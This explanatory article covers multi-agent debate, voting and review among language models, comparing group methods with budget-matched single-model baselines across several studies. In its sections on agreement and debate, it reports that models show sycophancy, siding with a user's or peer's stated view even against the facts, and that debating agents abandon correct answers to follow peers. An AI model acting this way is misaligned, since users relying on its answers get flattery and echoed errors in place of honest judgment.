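# Debate, critique and joint work between AI models

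## How models are set to work together, and what they are compared with

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, normally answers a request alone. In a multi-agent system, several models, or several copies of one, share the task. They may debate an exam question, check one another's code, draft and criticise a research report, or just talk. Each participant is called an *agent*, meaning a model together with its instructions and its own view of the conversation. A *same-model panel* consists of copies of one model, while a *mixed panel* combines different models, usually from different developers. People build these groups hoping that the exchange will catch mistakes or produce ideas that one model would have missed. Because a group costs several times as much to run as a single reply, it should be compared with one model given the same budget.

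### One question, several arrangements

Suppose three agents receive the same lease and are asked whether a tenant who gave notice on 10 April may leave on 30 June without owing any rent for July. The main text of the lease requires two months' notice, but an annex raises this to three, so the right answer is no. Agents A and B answer yes, citing the main text, while Agent C answers no, citing the annex.

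A vote counts only the answers, so yes wins by two to one and C's reason has no effect. The votes can also all come from one model. In a *majority vote over samples*, which researchers also call self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. The answers differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random.

In *multi-agent debate*, each agent answers, then reads the others' answers and reasons and revises its own answer, over one or more rounds. A vote over the last answers usually decides the group's answer. A and B may look up the annex and change their answers to no. Or C, outnumbered, may change to yes, so that the whole group agrees on the wrong answer.

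In review, one agent drafts an answer and another, the checker, looks for faults in it. In *cross-model review*, the checker is a different model. In *fresh-session review*, it is the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced the draft. Either kind of checker may catch a fault, such as a missing annex, but it may also pass a faulty draft or object to a good one.

An agent can also act as an *advocate*, arguing for an assigned position whether or not it would have chosen it. A *judge*, who may be a person or a model, reads both sides and decides. One advocate has to argue for no, so there is a good chance that the annex will come up, but the advocate for yes has to make a false answer sound as convincing as possible.

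An *aggregator* is a model that reads all three answers and writes or selects the final one. It can favor C over the majority because of the annex, which a vote count cannot do. It can also merge parts of several answers. Voting may not work for reports or programs, because no two outputs are identical. However, an aggregator may choose an answer for its writing rather than its accuracy.

### Three ways to spend more computing

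All of these methods use more computation than a single reply. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) sorts the extra computation by what each call to a model reads. With *more samples*, a fixed rule such as a vote combines several attempts, each made without seeing the others. With *longer thinking*, one line of work continues from its own earlier text, as when a model reasons at greater length or rereads its draft. With *communication*, a call reads what a separate line of work has produced. Debate is a form of communication, and so is the use of an aggregator, even if it reads the answers only once and the models that wrote them never see each other's. A plain vote counts as more samples, even among models from five developers.

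Sampling a model repeatedly can improve accuracy considerably, even when no answer draws on another. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method with 40 independent answers per question. It raised the score of PaLM-540B, a Google model of that time, on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

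Beating a single quick answer proves little, because a debate uses far more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works through an invented case in which three agents debate for two rounds. The question takes 400 tokens and an answer takes 100, so a quick answer uses 500. The first round uses 1,500. In the second, each agent also reads its two peers' answers, so each call uses 700 tokens and the round uses 2,100. The debate uses 3,600 tokens in total, 7.2 times as many as a quick answer.

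Suppose the quick answer is 60% accurate, a vote over the three first-round answers 68%, the debate 70%, and a vote over as many samples as fit in 3,600 tokens 72%. The debate beats the quick answer by ten points, but eight of those come from voting over three attempts. Using the remaining tokens for more samples would have added four points instead of the debate's two. The second round also gives every agent more time to think, so an agent might have corrected itself without reading its peers' answers. To measure the effect of the exchange, an experimenter must have some agents revise alone.

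A *budget-matched comparison* gives the single model the same budget as the group, measured in tokens, calls or money. The choice of measure can change the result, since one developer's tokens cost more than another's. Time is a separate constraint, because samples can run side by side, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first. The budgets do not have to match exactly, but the direction of the mismatch matters. If a single model does as well as the group on a smaller budget, the exchange has brought no gain at that budget. The group can be credited with a gain only if it beats a single model that had at least as large a budget. In the invented case, a single model that did as well with seven samples (3,500 tokens) would rule out a gain, while showing a gain would require beating eight (4,000). The single model must also have any tool the group uses, such as a program that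 runs tests on code.

Panels that mix different models need further controls. If such a panel beats a single model, the gain may come from its strongest member, or from the members making different errors, in which case a vote without discussion might have done equally well. The panel should therefore be compared with a vote among its own members without any exchange, and with its best member working alone on the whole budget.

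### Why a group might do better

The oldest argument for combining answers is that errors cancel. It dates back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) explain in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, majorities are more likely to choose correctly when individual votes are often correct and independent. If a question has two possible answers and three voters each have an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) and the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). With five such voters, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

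The gain from voting depends on the voters being independent. Suppose that all the voters are right or wrong together 60% of the time and vote independently the other 40%. Three voters then reach 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4% = 73.4%, a gain of 3.4 points over a single voter instead of 8.4. Voting theorists use a similar device, an outside "opinion leader" who sways the individual votes, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes as a standard way to model dependence.

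| Voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority right, all independent | Majority right, one shared draw 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.5% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 78.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 82.0% |

The right-hand column can never pass 82%, because 60% of the time any number of voters counts as only one. A common formula for the effective number of voters is K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), where K is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. At ρ = 0.6, five voters count as about one and a half. The formula is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide for votes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 among 16 samples from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a set of hard multiple-choice questions. By the formula, those 16 answers count as about two independent ones.

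Some of that correlation arises because questions differ in difficulty. A model that scores 70% may have a 70% chance of being right on every question, or it may always get the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong. In the second case, a vote over its samples still scores 70%. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a two-answer question that the model gets right 30% of the time, a majority vote of three samples is right 21.6% of the time.

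Voting can more easily pick the right answer when there are more options, because the right one can win with well under half the votes if the rest are spread across different wrong answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) bases the intuition for voting over samples on this pattern, in which different lines of reasoning often lead to the same correct answer while mistakes tend to differ. The assumption fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Different models also tend to be wrong on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, which is known as *correlated errors*. Copies of one model would be expected to share errors, but models from different developers do too.

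A group may also hold information that no single member has. For example, suppose three agents each see one coin toss and are asked whether the total number of heads is odd. One agent can only guess, and so can two agents who pool what they saw. Voting on the guesses produces only another guess, but if all three honestly report their tosses, they can work out the answer. The lease example would be a milder case if only C had received the annex.

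Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents read the same documents, no exchange between them can add information about the answer. Discussion may still help, because a model does not extract everything from a document in one reading. But it is then another way of processing the same evidence, so it should be compared with drawing more samples or reasoning for longer with the same amount of compute.

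The remaining hope is that checking work is easier than producing it. Multiplying factors to check that they give a large number is much easier than finding them. Someone who could not have written a program can still see from a failed test that it has a bug. But plenty of work can't be checked this way, and it is far from obvious that judging a legal argument takes less skill than making one.

Discussion can turn right answers wrong as well as wrong answers right, so even a useful checker has to deal with both kinds of change. Suppose a group has 70 of 100 two-answer questions right, and discussion flips one answer in five regardless of whether it was right. Six of the 30 wrong answers become right, but 14 of the 70 right ones become wrong. The score falls to 62 because a group that starts out mostly right has more to lose than to gain from random changes. If a checker allows every good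 change and blocks nine in ten of the bad ones, the group gains six right answers, loses 1.4 on average, and ends at 74.6.

### When agreement is evidence

People tend to trust a group more when its members agree, and this is justified if the members vote independently. When three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92.7% of the time if all three agree, but only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter, if they split two to one. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the general rule, which depends only on the margin. If the majority leads by d votes, the chance that it is right is 1 / (1 + (0.3/0.7)^d). With fourteen such voters, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

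With the shared draw from before, three voters are unanimous in 75% of cases instead of 37%, but when they are, they are right only 74.5% of the time. Most of this agreement is *echo*, which is agreement that adds no evidence because the agents copied each other or share the same bias.

Agents in a debate can copy each other's answers. In a simple model that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses, each agent in each round either keeps its answer or, with some fixed probability, adopts that of a randomly chosen peer. Average accuracy stays at 70% throughout. The agents always end up unanimous, and their answer is right 70% of the time, so the exchange loses the accuracy that a vote at the start would have gained. But if A and B change to no after looking up the annex, they agree with C for a reason they have checked. Nobody can tell from the final tally alone whether agents copied an answer or checked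 it.

Language models are known to show *sycophancy*, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines as a tendency to side with what the user says or hints at, even where the facts or good sense point the other way. It is usually blamed on training on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the assistant to score well on that prediction. If the raters like being agreed with, the score will reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that training then multiplies the odds of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time before this training, a score advantage that multiplies those odds by 2.7 raises the rate to about 40%. A model that never endorsed the mistake would stay at zero, so this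 step amplifies an existing tendency.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of open models from successive stages of training to find where sycophancy comes from. The models already leaned towards a claim in the prompt before any assistant training, and a professor's claim swayed even these early models more than an unreliable stranger's did.

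The early models mostly keep a stated answer when the user objects, and every version with assistant training gives it up more often. This increase appears as soon as a model has learned to imitate example conversations, before any training on preferences, so human approval cannot fully explain it. Putting the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X is a wrong option, before the question overturned 12–52% of the trained models' correct answers. Sending it after the model had answered overturned 61–100%. These were mostly small models giving one-letter answers without reasoning, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

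An agent usually receives a peer's answer the way it receives a user's opinion, as text in its prompt. In a debate, that answer arrives after the agent has taken a position. *Sycophancy between agents* is when an agent adopts a peer's position without a reason that supports it. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*.

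## Copies of one model debating questions with known answers

Researchers usually test debate on exam questions with known answers, so they can count how often a group is right. The first results, in 2023, were encouraging, but most of debate's advantage over a single model disappeared when later experimenters gave the single model a better prompt or several attempts.

### The first experiments

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, debate arithmetic, school mathematics and factual questions. Most debates had three agents and two rounds. To illustrate the procedure, suppose the agents are asked to compute 12 + 7 × 9, which is 75.

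1. Each agent receives the question separately and writes out its working and an answer. Say that two agents multiply first and get 75, while the third adds first and gets 171.
2. A program pastes the other two agents' replies into each agent's conversation and asks it to use them as additional information for an updated answer.
3. Each agent replies again. The third agent may find the slip in its own working, or it may give way simply because it is outnumbered.
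4. The program repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds and takes the most common final answer.

Nobody assigns the agents a side, and they do not have to disagree.

On arithmetic, a single copy got 67% right and the debating group got about 82%. On GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, the score rose from 77% to 85%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, it rose from 64% to 71%. Du and colleagues also reported cases where every agent started with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one, which could not happen if the agents simply voted on their first answers.

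These figures are mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced the chatbot. They were also weak evidence that the exchange itself helped. On GSM8K, a vote without discussion scored 81%, which accounts for half of the gain. Each test had only 100 questions, so the other four points are about as large as the standard error of a single score. The factual questions had no vote for comparison. In debate, the agents also sometimes settled on a wrong answer and confidently endorsed it.

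### Debate against a better prompt

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, compared this method with four later ones, which add features such as assigned roles, a judge or a rule for stopping early. They tested all five on nine benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming, using four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each debate method used about six model calls per question.

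Five debate methods were compared with a single model that answered directly, answered after an instruction to think step by step (chain of thought), or took a vote over several step-by-step answers. None of the five significantly beat one chain-of-thought answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

GPT-4o-mini's scores on MMLU help explain why earlier papers had been more positive. A direct answer scored 65.3%, the debate method of Du and colleagues 74.7%, one step-by-step answer 80.7% and the vote 82.1%. Comparing the debate only with the direct answer would have shown a gain of nine points. Across all methods and benchmarks, debates with this model beat direct answers in 34 of 45 cases, so Zhang and colleagues did reproduce the earlier finding. But this is weak evidence for debate, because adding one sentence to the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning helps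 more.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to debate. In Zhang and colleagues' versions, two of the five methods, including the original one, did not explicitly ask the agents to think step by step. Adding that instruction improved their scores, so part of the six-point deficit on MMLU may come from the prompt rather than the discussion.

With GPT-4o-mini, the original method beat a single step-by-step answer on GSM8K (94.9% against 93.6%) and on MATH, a set of competition problems (75.4% against 72.9%). It tied with the single answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and trailed it on the other six benchmarks. On MATH it also beat the vote, which scored 74.0%.

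Increasing the debate from two rounds to four, or from three agents to nine, usually left the score unchanged or lowered it, though one method improved steadily on GSM8K as agents were added. Extra tokens helped the vote more than the debates, which generally scored lower than the vote when both used a similar number of tokens.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's answers with direct answers, counting how many wrong answers the method corrected and how many right ones it made wrong. Three methods did a lot of both, while the other two, including the original, changed fewer answers in either direction.

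One transcript shows that agents may change their answers for little reason. Asked "What is the feeling of one having fun?", two of three agents chose "pleasure" and the third chose "laughter". After reading each other's replies, all three switched, so the majority answer moved from "pleasure" to "laughter", although no agent had argued more than that both words fit. Zhang and colleagues present this as an illustration and did not count how often it happens.

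### The vote inside every debate

Every debate begins with separate answers, so an experimenter can take a vote on them and then see whether discussion improves on the result. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did this with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. The seven benchmarks included arithmetic, medicine and predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

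Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages the results over both models and all the benchmarks. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, the group's answer after two rounds of debate 71.5%, and a vote over the five answers the group gave before debating 74.7%. Debate gained 4.5 points over a single answer, while voting without debate gained 7.6. The last two rows of the table split that average by type of question.

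| Average accuracy | Single answer | After two rounds of debate | Vote over the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Both models, all benchmarks | 67.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| Both models, arithmetic and GSM8K | 78.9% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| Both models, the other five benchmarks | 62.3% | 67.5% | 67.6% |

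Almost all of the vote's lead came from the two mathematics benchmarks. Voting should do best there, because wrong answers can be spread over many different numbers. Debate and voting were about level on the other benchmarks. Debate was ahead on formal logic with both models, but only by one or two questions out of 126.

More rounds lowered the average, to 69.5% after three and 69.1% after five. Letting each agent read only some of its peers' replies made little difference after two rounds (71.6%). A design in which one central agent merged the replies scored 63.2%, worse than a single answer.

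Choi and colleagues repeated two of the tests with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 75.7%, debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. Without the vote for comparison, the 18-point gain over a single answer would have seemed to come from debate.

They also tried news summaries, where a vote is impossible. They scored the best agent in each round by its word overlap with a reference summary, and the scores barely changed. Word overlap is a crude measure of a summary, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

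### Why accuracy may stand still

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose an agent's weights are 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so that it is right 70% of the time. It reads five answers from copies with the same weights. On average 3.5 of them are right, which brings the weights to 10.5 and 4.5, and 10.5 out of 15 is again 70%. In any particular debate the agent's chance of being right may go up or down. Five right answers would raise it to 80%, and two right and three wrong would lower it to 60%. But these movements cancel on average. If pₜ is an agent's probability of answering correctly after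 round t, then

E[pₜ | what happened up to round t − 1] = pₜ₋₁,

where E stands for the expected value. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way: it changes with every bet, but the expected change is zero.

The result holds for an agent if its chance of being right equals the average chance among the agents it reads. Copies of one model with the same prompt start with equal chances, and their chances stay equal if they all read one another. Choi and colleagues extend the result to a group's overall belief when the agents differ.

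A vote, by contrast, can turn a small lead for the right answer into a reliable decision, but the guarantee that Choi and colleagues prove applies only to large groups. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, it needs more than 100 voters. They give a separate result for small groups, such as the groups of five voters in their experiments.

Like agents that copy each other at random, a group can therefore drift into agreement and end up less accurate than a vote, even if no single agent becomes less accurate.

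How much this proves depends on whether agents learn the way the mathematical model assumes. In the model, agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a careful proof influences them as much as a lucky guess. People who favor debate expect the better argument to win more often. The mathematics describes what happens when that expectation is false but does not refute it, and only experiments can show how often it is false.

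Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the five agents by round and describe the curves as essentially flat. That fits the theory, but in the arithmetic test with Qwen, accuracy seems to have fallen. A single answer scored 81%, while the group scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. Agents that had merely drifted into agreement should have finished near 81%, so the exchange probably did harm in this test.

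They then tested three changes to the debate meant to preserve right answers. The first used the answer key to make any agent that gave the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy with Qwen rose above 82%, so agents in ordinary debate were giving right answers and later abandoning them. The other two were practical because they used the majority answer instead of the key. In one, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. These two averaged 74% to 76%, better than ordinary debate but below the plain vote's 76.9%.

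### When discussion helps and when it hurts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes the effect of a round with two rates: how often wrong agents become right, and how often right agents become wrong. Say that 30% of the wrong agents correct themselves in each round and 10% of the right ones go astray. If a share p of the agents is right, the change in one round is

change = 0.3 × (1 − p) − 0.1 × p.

The two terms balance when p is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. A group that starts at 80% gains 6 points and loses 8, so it falls to 78%, then to 76.8% after another round. A group that starts at 60% gains 12 points and loses 6, so it rises to 66%, then to 69.6%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 75%. Discussion therefore lowers the accuracy of a group that starts above 75% and raises it for one that starts below, even though an agent with a wrong answer is three times as likely to correct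 it as an agent with a right answer is to abandon it.

These rates will not really stay fixed, because an agent is more likely to change its mind when four peers disagree with it than when one does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also considers a version in which the chance of switching grows in proportion to the number of peers with the other answer. Average accuracy then stays constant if right and wrong peers are equally persuasive, as in the theory of Choi and colleagues, and keeps rising if right peers are more persuasive. In a third version, large majorities have disproportionate influence, so discussion strengthens whichever side already leads by enough.

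So the dispute is about whether right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. Counting changes of mind in transcripts is not enough to settle it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each question right and answers each one a second time without seeing any peers' answers. On average, 21 of every 100 answers go from wrong to right and another 21 from right to wrong. The corrections in a debate transcript may all come from this random variation, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group of agents that revise alone.

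### How many votes a debate could buy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the number of single answers that cost as many tokens as one debate. For K agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as round one, it is

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r.

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, so r = 0.5 means that the answer is as long as the question. Three agents and two rounds make 3 × 2 = 6 calls. In the second round, each agent also reads two answers. Each of those six answers uses half a call's tokens, which adds the equivalent of 3 calls. The debate uses as many tokens as nine calls, so a fair comparison is a vote over nine single answers.

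Larger debates get expensive quickly. With r still at 0.5 and agents reading only the latest replies, a five-agent debate costs as much as 35 single answers if it runs for three rounds, and 65 if it runs for five. If the program pastes in the whole discussion each time, the five-round debate costs as much as 150 single answers.

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the vote used five calls and the two-round debate used fifteen. The vote matched or beat the debate in eight of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, so in those cases the extra calls spent on debate brought no gain. The debate did better in the other six, but because it used three times as many calls, we can't tell whether it would have beaten a fifteen-call vote.

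### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to the published results of nine studies, including those of Zhang and Choi. His paper is a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. He collected 516 combinations of group design, model and benchmark, including systems for programming and web research as well as debates over exam questions.

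Most of the groups did worse than one ordinary answer, with an average difference of −3.2 percentage points across all groups. Compared with a vote, or with a single model given the same amount of a resource such as thinking tokens, the average difference was −4.2 points, and the group did no better in 74% of the comparisons. Debates among equals, the design this section covers, averaged −3.5 points.

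Groups that beat a single answer often failed to beat a vote, which is a stronger baseline. Five studies allowed the same group to be compared with both. In those studies, the group beat the single answer in 123 cases but did not beat the vote in 53 of them. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer had been large enough to distinguish from chance.

He then applied the rule about which side used more resources. In 356 of the 516 cases, a single-model method did at least as well as the group while using no more of the measured resources. In 51, the group beat a single-model method that had at least as many resources. The other 109 are inconclusive because the group won but used more resources than the single-model method.

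Some of those 51 wins will be luck. Among the 474 comparisons with a vote or a matched budget, 35 groups were ahead and 171 were behind by more than the usual margin of error. If groups and single models were equally good, chance would produce about 12 on each side. A few groups probably had a real advantage, but many more had a real disadvantage.

In eight of the nine studies, the average gain over these stronger baselines was negative. The exception was *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a 2026 study by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, where the average was +2.0 points. On MMLU-Pro, debate scored 70.0% and a method with an aggregator scored 71.4%, against 68.7% for a vote over ten samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi read these only two comparisons off published curves of accuracy against computation, at points where the amount of computation was comparable but not matched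 question by question. He therefore treats both as unresolved.

Gains also depend on who runs the test and how much the single model is allowed to think. A system called MAS-Orchestra beat a single model by 8.9 points in the paper that introduced it and trailed by 2.4 points in a later study, though the two used different benchmarks and models. In another study, groups beat a single model by 7.7 points when each model could think for only 100 tokens, but trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points when the limit was 500 or more.

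The audit does not show how often groups succeed in the literature as a whole. Six of the nine studies began as skeptical checks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a search protocol, and Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 cases. The average stays negative when any one study is left out, but this check cannot correct for favorable studies missing from the audit.

### Five agents with the same question

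Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debated for three rounds, using 19,571 tokens per question, and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 separate answers used 13,982 tokens per question and got 58.1% right.

The difference of 1.5 points (before rounding) has a 95% interval from −6.5 to +3.5, so debate may have been slightly better or noticeably worse, but a large benefit is unlikely. A vote over just the five first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens than the debate and scored 0.8 points lower, again well within the margin of error.

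In another version, he replaced each peer's message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length. The agents still scored 55.0%, 1.7 points less than in the real debate. Much of what looks like learning from peers may come from having a second chance to answer, although the test was too small to measure this precisely.

After the debate, all five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have accepted wrong ones far more often after the debate.

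A form of exchange that uses less compute did worse. A *mixture of agents*, in which an aggregator combines earlier answers, scored 7.2 points lower than a vote using the same amount of compute (interval −11.8 to −2.8). The experiment could not test longer thinking, because this model has no mode for it and used fewer tokens when told to think more.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof that an exchange adds no information applies here because all five copies received the same question. What they write depends only on that question, what the model already knew and random choices of wording unrelated to the right answer. The transcript H therefore gives no information about the answer Y beyond what the copies already share, X. This is written I(Y; H | X) = 0.

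The proof does not rule out that debate can help a model that overlooks things. Reading another copy's working may show the model a step it skipped, as rereading its own might.

### Five agents with different evidence

The argument changes when each agent holds evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task modelled on the "hidden profile" tasks that psychologists use with human groups. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favored the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. The answer was easy with the evidence combined, and one copy that received all of it got 92.5% right, using 777 tokens.

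| Arrangement, 200 questions | Right answers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate with unrelated messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over 5 answers with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

The debate scored 17 points higher than the vote with about the same compute. Voting made the results worse because most agents chose the wrong candidate based on their own part of the evidence, and adding voters made that outcome more certain. This fits the earlier example of the three coin tosses.

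But the debate was still worse than guessing, which gives 25% with four candidates. Even agents who read messages about other questions did better. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases, so the discussion usually lacked the evidence they needed. Agreement then made the mistake hard to correct. In a further set of transcripts, 79% of the first answers named the wrong candidate. When an agent's four peers agreed with its wrong answer, the agent changed it only 4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% when the messages were unrelated. The unrelated messages probably helped by breaking up a wrong consensus, which pushed the agents closer to random guessing.

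The comparison with 30 votes was added after the main analysis. In the planned comparison, which used a pool of only five votes, the debate scored 7.3 points higher than the vote. A stricter estimate of the vote's performance reduced this lead to 3.5 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the test does not prove that the content of the messages helped. Its clearest result is the gap between 18% and 92.5%. When one model can be given all the documents, it is better to do that than to distribute them among a group and rely on the agents to report what they have.

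The group did even worse in a small trial with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B. One copy with all the evidence answered all 50 questions correctly, while the debating group got none right. The agents put 94% of their text into private thinking, which their peers could not read.

### What defenders of debate reply

Some of the strongest replies come from people who found that debate did badly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks are too simple. One of their examples asks for the markup on a television that costs a shop $136.50 and sells for $180. A model that knows the formula can solve this alone, and a model that doesn't is unlikely to get help from copies of itself. They expect debate to help more on problems that require several kinds of knowledge. That is plausible, but it mainly supports using agents that differ, since five copies of one model all know the same things.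 Scores did improve when they tried debates between two different models.

They also object that agents currently exchange whole answers and tend to react to the conclusion instead of looking for the step where their reasoning diverged. None of the methods they tested works step by step, so the poor results don't rule out that approach. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to show that improvement is possible, but how agents should recognize a right answer without the key is still unsolved.

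The original experiments include credible reports of debate finding an answer that no agent had at the start, which a vote cannot do. However, a single model can also reach a new answer by reconsidering its work, so the debate may not have been necessary in those cases. Du and colleagues tested a single agent that reflected on its own answer. It scored below the debate, but it also used far fewer model calls than the three debating agents.

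Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which an exchange could help: the agents hold different evidence, they make different errors, or something outside the group checks their changes. His two rates support the case for an outside check. If a test blocks half of the harmful changes, the rate at which correct agents switch to wrong answers drops from 10% to 5%. The balance point then rises from 75% to about 86%, so the group that started at 80% would improve.

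There is some evidence that debate helps when the agents have an outside check on their answers. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the AgentVerse method runs the programs its agents write and shows them the results. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 85.6% on a programming benchmark, against 78.0% for a single step-by-step answer. The gain may come from running the code rather than discussing it, because the single model could not run anything. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a debate about Python problems with split evidence and an outside check. It scored 8.7 points higher than a version with unrelated messages, but with only 80 problems, the uncertainty interval ran from −1.3 to +18.8 points.

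Defenders of debate can also point out that both experiments that took a vote from the debate's own first answers relied mainly on small open models, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current systems. A better model might recognize a good argument more reliably, which would make debate more likely to reach the right answer. But it would also start from a higher score, with fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to lose. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues of tasks that require tools, in which the benefit of adding agents levelled off once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks.

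## Panels of different models, and one model playing several parts

Copies of one model share its blind spots, so the obvious response to the poor results of same-model debate is to use different models. How much this can help depends on how often the models make different mistakes. A cheaper alternative is to instruct one model to play several people.

### How differently models fail

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. In a panel of three, two models with the same wrong answer outvote the one that is right.

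Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to make similar mistakes. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. This is a problem for mixed panels, because the natural way to build one is to take the best model from each of several developers. Some of the similarity may come from wrong answer keys. When a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, and such questions probably make up a larger share of the few that strong models miss. Still, 60% is well below 100%, and one model is often right where another is wrong, so the models in a mixed panel can still correct some of each other's mistakes.

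### Mixed panels in debate

After getting poor results from same-model debate, Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple change that works with any debate method, in which an agent picks a model at random from a list of candidates each time it replies. All five of their debate methods improved. However, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out in an appendix to *PACE* that they compared the mixed version only with single quick answers, and that it did not always beat a panel of copies of the better model. Their result therefore supports mixing models within a debate, but does not show that debate is worth using in the first place.

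*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same variant with two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The mixed panel averaged 79.7% over six benchmarks, compared with 79.0% for a debate among copies of Qwen and 77.7% for copies of Llama, and used about half as many tokens as either. But on four of the six benchmarks, one of the same-model debates scored higher. The mixed panel had the highest average because neither model was better at everything. Qwen's copies did better on commonsense questions and school mathematics, and Llama's on competition mathematics. Choosing the better same-model debate for each benchmark would have given an average of 80.3%.

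A larger comparison had a similar result. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods on text questions and on questions about images. The methods were the original one from Du and colleagues; Div-MAD, in which one agent has to contradict the other; and DMAD, in which each agent uses a different reasoning technique. For each method, they compared a panel of three different models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to the best and worst single-model panels.

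| Debate method | Worst same-model panel | Mixed panel | Best same-model panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| DMAD, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Original, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Div-MAD, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| DMAD, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

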